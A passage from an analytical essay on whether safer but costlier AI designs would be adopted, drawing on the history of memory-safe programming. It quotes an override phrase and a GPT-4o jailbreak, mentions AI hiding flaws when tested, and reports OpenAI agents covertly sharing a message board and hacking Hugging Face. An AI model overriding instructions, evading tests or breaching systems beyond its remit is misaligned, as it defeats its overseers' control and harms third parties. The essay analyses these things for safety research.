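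Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Lifland (2026) gave this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and thought it slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. For the same reason, the company probably loses much less than half of a three-month lead.

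The group expected more from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The group estimated that if the wait applied throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because both forecasts come from the same model of AI progress, they don't independently confirm each other.

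The delay was meant to do more than postpone dangerous capabilities. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if those capabilities arrive almost as soon as before. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much safer the next model will be, or what the company would have done in those weeks anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training regardless. Another replied that the staff transfers, at least, were a real sacrifice.

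Anthropic made the decision itself, but under pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the company sometimes did the right thing even when that hurt it, sometimes didn't, and sometimes had little choice.

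### When alignment made the product better

Some alignment work has gained developers more than they spent on it. The best-known example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned only to continue a text. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. OpenAI hired people to write good answers and rank the model's own, then used reinforcement learning to make the model produce the kind of answers these people preferred.

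People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The alignment training took little computing. For the largest model, its two main stages took 4.9 and 60 units of computing, about 1.8 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. This leaves out the pay of the people who wrote and ranked answers. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training.

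OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to adopt this method, because a model that follows instructions is much easier to sell. The safety gains were less consistent. InstructGPT produced less offensive text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be offensive. Customers could see at once that it was more helpful, but the harm it might do to other people, like a memory-safety flaw, was hard for them to see.

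More recent evidence suggests that alignment matters commercially for agents too. The OpenAI model that staff lost access to in 2026 could work on hard problems for a long time, but this persistence also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and improve the model's alignment on long tasks. An agent that needs constant supervision saves its users little work, so this kind of alignment makes the product more useful. Safeguards can also make a product possible, since under its own policy OpenAI could not have released Astra without stronger ones.

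The evidence that safety helps a company in other ways is weaker. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice when candidates they had lost told them this. He thought customers sometimes had a similar effect. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one morning's price is weak evidence of whether investors would accept a longer delay.

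## Would safer but costlier AI be adopted in the same way?

AI researchers have already compared their systems with memory-unsafe software, but mostly to argue about how to build AI, not about who would adopt a safer kind. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) compares prompt injection to memory corruption. The Morris worm worked because a server stored strangers' input next to the address of its own next instruction. Similarly, a language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one string with no strict boundary, so text meant as data can act as a command. From September 2022 to July 2024, people could get past the instructions given to OpenAI's models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

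The group, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also compares safety training to security features that engineers add late. Companies usually train a model on a huge amount of text and only then use examples to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, but no set of examples can cover every possible input. GPT-4o refused to name tools for breaking into a car when the researchers asked in English or Japanese, but it listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver when they asked in Japanese for an answer in English.

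Williams-King and colleagues expect attackers to keep winning until developers build safety in from the start. In one approach they discuss, an AI system must prove that its proposed action is harmless, and a simple program checks the proof. People could then rely on the checker without trusting the AI. But the proof would have to cover things that are hard to define mathematically, such as what people intend.

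They say little about price, and their best figure comes from NASA, which spent about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. Average professional code has 15 to 50. NASA therefore spent $75 per line each year on a program with about 4 bugs, instead of the 6,000 to 20,000 expected at the average rate. Few companies would pay this for ordinary software.

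They also write that decades of research on securing C and C++ had little success. That is true of adoption, since hardly anyone used CCured, Cyclone or SoftBound, but all three did stop the errors they were designed to stop. AI researchers could likewise find a safe design that companies don't adopt.

### The argument in five premises

Somebody who expects this could argue from the history of C as follows:

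1. A safe design for AI will cost more to build or run than the usual kind.
2. Developers will refuse the design if its extra cost is above some low limit.
3. Partial fixes, such as safety training and monitoring, will meanwhile satisfy most of the demand for safety.
4. Uptake will begin only when the cost falls or the design brings other gains, such as faster development.
5. The design will then spread through new systems first, while old ones stay in use.

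If this is right, a safe but expensive design would do little good for years, and researchers should worry about its cost long before they finish it.

### What the extra cost buys

Nobody can say how much a safe design will cost before it exists, and it could have drawbacks other than price. AI Impacts considers one proposal, training the most advanced AI systems to have human values, and expects the result to perform very well at a reasonable price but to arrive late. A company would then have to wait for a safe system rather than pay more to run one, and in a close race the delay may do it more harm than a higher price would.

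The cost may also depend on when the work starts. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) cites an estimate for the US Defense Department that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding safety features near the end costs more and sometimes isn't feasible. C fits this pattern. Its designers left out array lengths, and adding them became expensive once millions of lines of code relied on their absence.

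Some alignment work has not reduced performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which alignment training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but larger ones more capable. A performance loss measured on today's models may therefore be a poor guide to how later ones will be affected.

In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger said he hated the term "alignment tax" because it implies that a developer who pays the tax then has an aligned system. He thought that people who call the tax negative were also ignoring assurance, the work of finding out whether a system is safe. For example, a company that wants people to approve important decisions may need weeks to discuss each result, while a rival that lets its AI decide needs milliseconds.

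A team that pays for memory safety is much more likely to get it than a developer that pays for safer AI. Memory safety is precisely defined, and the Rust compiler checks most of it, but no program can check whether an AI system reliably pursues what people intend. A developer could pay for more expensive training, lose customers because of it, and still release a system that deceives its users.

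The researchers featured on Light Blue Touchpaper attributed the slow adoption of memory safety partly to a lack of information. This problem is worse for AI, because a software maker can tell which language its programmers used, while an AI company may not know whether its product has the safety property it is trying to sell.

Krueger's objection applies most strongly to designs that are only more expensive versions of current training, and less to designs with a narrow guarantee that someone can check. CaMeL, for example, prevents the text of an email from adding a step to an agent's plan. A company that accepts CaMeL's lower success rate gets that protection, though this is far short of alignment.

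### How much developers will pay

There is little evidence for a low limit on acceptable overhead in either field. For C, the data behind the famous 10 percent limit fit a limit of 1 percent equally well. For AI, Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more safety restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways too. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted overheads of about 20 percent for particular safeguards, so 10 percent isn't a fixed limit for AI.

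Whether developers will accept a safety tax probably depends on more than its size. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *Safety tax functions* that a sudden rise may be harder to coordinate than a gradual one, and that people may be more willing to pay once than indefinitely. He thinks a tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, while a 1,000-fold tax would need "very serious coordination". The pauses of 2026 were short, so they are weak evidence about a tax that companies would have to pay for as long as they sell AI.

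Competition could make the limit lower than it was for software. In a passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American AI companies are only a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* plans for a leading company that is 1 to 12 months ahead, and assumes that the company will be inclined to proceed despite a large risk of an AI takeover.

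*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes a formal model of such a race. In the model, each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes.

A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows why a race can discourage safety. Two companies each expect to earn $10 billion. A safe design costs its user $1 billion, and a company that adopts it alone also loses $3 billion of sales to its rival. Every unsafe system causes accidents that cost both companies $2 billion each on average, no matter which of them built it. One company's earnings then depend on both decisions:

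| | Rival adopts the safe design | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company adopts it | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| Company does not | $11 billion | $6 billion |

Each company earns $2 billion more by refusing the safe design, whatever its rival does. Both therefore refuse it and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $9 billion each if both had adopted it.

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios put it in July 2026. Google did not face one when it chose Rust for Android. A memory-safety flaw in a rival's phone did Google little harm, and Google kept most of the savings from Rust whatever other phone makers did. A catastrophe caused by one AI company could hurt all the others, so a company that pays for safety when its rivals don't still faces much of the danger.

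Concern about safety can even be a reason to keep racing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined a company that believes AI has about an 80 percent chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and 60 percent if a rival does. By that company's estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But any company that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason this way, and they can't all be the most careful.

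A rule that binds everyone would remove the dilemma. If a law required the safe design in the example, each company would earn $3 billion more than without the law, so both should support it. Such a rule may be easier to agree on for AI than for software, because only a few companies build the most advanced AI, while thousands of teams write C.

Some of those companies have asked for coordination. Amodei called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and proposed legislation that would include outside testing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, and Fortune quoted Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for greater coordination. Signing a letter is easy, but Microsoft and Google never asked for a law requiring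 all their competitors to leave C++.

### Partial fixes

AI companies rely on safety training, classifiers and monitors much as Microsoft relied on canaries and address randomization. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog defends this approach, which it calls "Bumpers". It argues that existing methods can probably align early human-level AI adequately, at least under ideal circumstances. It also argues that researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt will work. The post concedes that this approach largely gives up on principled safety arguments that would justify high confidence.

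If that view is right, partial fixes are popular because nothing better is ready, not because they have reduced demand for a better design. Both explanations were partly true of C. Before 2015, Microsoft had no practical alternative to C for its lowest-level code. But Cyclone had existed since 2002, and mitigations made it easier to ignore.

AI agents offer a more direct comparison, because people can already choose between more and less secure ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model use the files, email and other accounts on a person's computer. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, where people "star" projects they like. By then it also had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, 5 of them critical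 and 41 of high severity.

Other developers have written alternatives to OpenClaw that put security first and accept fewer features. These were less popular, though OpenClaw also had the advantage of being first. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three alternatives, including one designed for security, and found that all four fed trusted and untrusted text into the model together, which makes prompt injection possible. The researchers thought that well-known methods from operating systems could fix many of the flaws, but that some of the things agents do are insecure by design. They also noted that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, so some developers run the whole agent inside a protected environment instead.

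Partial fixes may do more harm in AI than they did in C programs. Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that arises as alignment improves. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it doesn't do what its users ask. A better aligned system is useful, so its owner has a strong reason to deploy it, even though it still makes mistakes and nobody knows how it works. A partial fix can therefore lead to the deployment of a dangerous system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. Stack canaries, a partial fix for C programs, had no such effect because people were already running the programs they protected.

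In Krueger's example, a system would earn its owner $1 billion but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 deaths on average. Even at $1 million per life, the expected loss is $8 billion, or eight times the profit, and almost all of it falls on people other than the owner.

### What would start the uptake

The most widely used alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the leading companies probably adopted it because they could not compete without it, not because they worried about human extinction. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, though the computing alone came to only 1.8 percent. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three by the time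 Leike wrote, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

RLHF, like Java, had a benefit that users could see within weeks. A design that prevents rare catastrophes would have to gain adoption without such a quick, visible benefit. Google's yearly counts of flaws showed Rust's benefit, but an AI catastrophe may happen only once, if at all, so similar counts may not show the benefit of a safer design.

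Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the usual kind of AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a safer design has a 0.1 percent chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent with the usual kind (0.99¹⁰) and about 99 percent with the safer one (0.999¹⁰). Most of the time, neither would cause a catastrophe in those ten years, and a company that had paid for the safer design would see no benefit in its record.

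Smaller failures are easier to count, as OpenClaw's list of flaws shows, but it is unclear how well they predict large ones. Security researchers have seen attackers use memory errors to take control of machines so often that they treat almost any such error as dangerous. Alignment researchers have no comparable record, and they disagree about which failures are warnings of larger ones.

Serious failures can also go unnoticed. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company found out only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Flaws in C code can also stay hidden for years, but Williams-King and colleagues point out that an AI system, like some malware, could conceal its flaws by behaving well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

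A disaster might lead companies to adopt a safe AI design if one were ready at the time. Hendrycks and Mazeika quote an economist as saying that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around", and they recommend preparing safety methods in advance. Heartbleed became public a year before Rust 1.0, so OpenSSL's developers had no fast memory-safe language to switch to. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI used the measures it had available, which were pauses, monitoring and more secure systems for research. This is a reason to work on a safe design even if no company would adopt it today.

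### Old code and old models

Old C code stays in use for decades, but AI companies replace their main models within months. If a company's next model used a safe design, most of its customers could be using that design within a year, and no one would have to convert the old model. Adoption could therefore be far faster in AI than in software once it began.

A new design might need different training software, data and chips as well as new models, and researchers with different skills. Companies have spent enormous sums on all of these for the present kind of AI. If they switched, they would also give up what they have learned about making it work. A safeguard that surrounds an ordinary model, as CaMeL does, leaves this investment intact, so companies can adopt it gradually, which also helped Rust spread. Adopting a completely new kind of AI would be more like Google rewriting all of Android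 at once.

Old models can also outlive their replacements. Once a company has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can go on running it.

Leaving some unsafe systems in use matters much more in AI than in software. Android could keep its old C++ code because flaws in it become rarer with age and phone owners can live with a few dozen serious flaws a year that Google then fixes. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people can't tolerate even one existential catastrophe, because they couldn't recover from it.

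One way to measure safety is to count "nines" of reliability. A system that avoids failure with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. If a system has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the average wait for one is 100 years, and another nine increases that to 1,000 years.

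Suppose ten developers each run a system with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and nine of them switch to a design with no risk. The total risk falls from 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent a year, to 1 percent. For memory-safety flaws, a reduction of about 90 percent would be a great success. But a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years, and the remaining developer is the one least willing to pay for the safer design.

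The example assumes that the safe systems offer no protection against the unsafe one. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against carelessly built or misused AI. If he is right, adoption by the leading companies could protect people from the other companies' systems. Adoption by the leaders would also be enough if only the most advanced systems were dangerous and the other companies never caught up.

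### A long-shot project in invented numbers

Researchers who are looking for a completely new and safer kind of AI will probably fail. Whether the search is still worthwhile depends on three things, which multiply together:

value = chance of success × chance of adoption at a given cost × benefit if adopted

Every number that follows is invented. Suppose a project has a 2 percent chance of finding a safe design, and adopting that design would be worth $1 trillion. Suppose also that if the design doubles the cost of running AI, it has a 5 percent chance of being adopted. The project is then worth 0.02 × 0.05 × $1 trillion = $1 billion. The table shows its value at lower running costs, and with twice the chance of success.

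| Extra cost of the design | Chance of adoption | Value at a 2% chance of success | Value at a 4% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 30% | 20% | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 10% | 50% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| None | 90% | $18 billion | $36 billion |

When the extra cost is 100 percent, doubling the chance of success adds $1 billion, while cutting the cost to 30 percent adds $3 billion. Cutting the cost would be worthwhile even if the cheaper design were harder to find, as long as the chance of success, which starts at 2 percent, stayed above 0.5 percent. When the extra cost is only 10 percent, doubling the chance of success adds $10 billion and removing the cost adds $8 billion. The chance of adoption can't rise above 100 percent, so each further cut in cost brings a smaller proportional gain, while a 2 percent chance of success has much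 more room to rise.

Given Krueger's objection, the 2 percent should be the chance of finding a design that developers can verify is safe. If nobody can confirm that a design works, perhaps nobody will pay for it, even if it does work.

The answer also changes if one unsafe developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose there are five leading developers, each decides independently, and the design helps only if all five adopt it. At an extra cost of 10 percent, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, and the project is worth about $0.6 billion. Doubling the project's chance of success raises its value to $1.25 billion. Removing the extra cost instead raises the chance that all five adopt the design to 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and the project's value to nearly $12 billion. In reality the developers would influence each other, which makes the difference smaller. A law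 that covered all five could have much the same effect as removing the extra cost, even if the design remained more expensive.

Costs can also fall after someone finds a working design. Anthropic's classifiers needed far less computing within about a year, and Rust's designers drew on Cyclone, which had found few users. A project with a very small chance of success may therefore do best to look for any design that works and reduce its cost later, provided there is time.

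Some uses can justify a high cost from the start. Leike thought that even a 100-fold performance tax might be acceptable for alignment research inside a company. A design meant for that purpose might have a 50 percent chance of adoption even at twice the usual cost. Cutting the cost could then at most double the project's value, by raising that chance to 100 percent, and most of the gains would have to come from making the project more likely to succeed.
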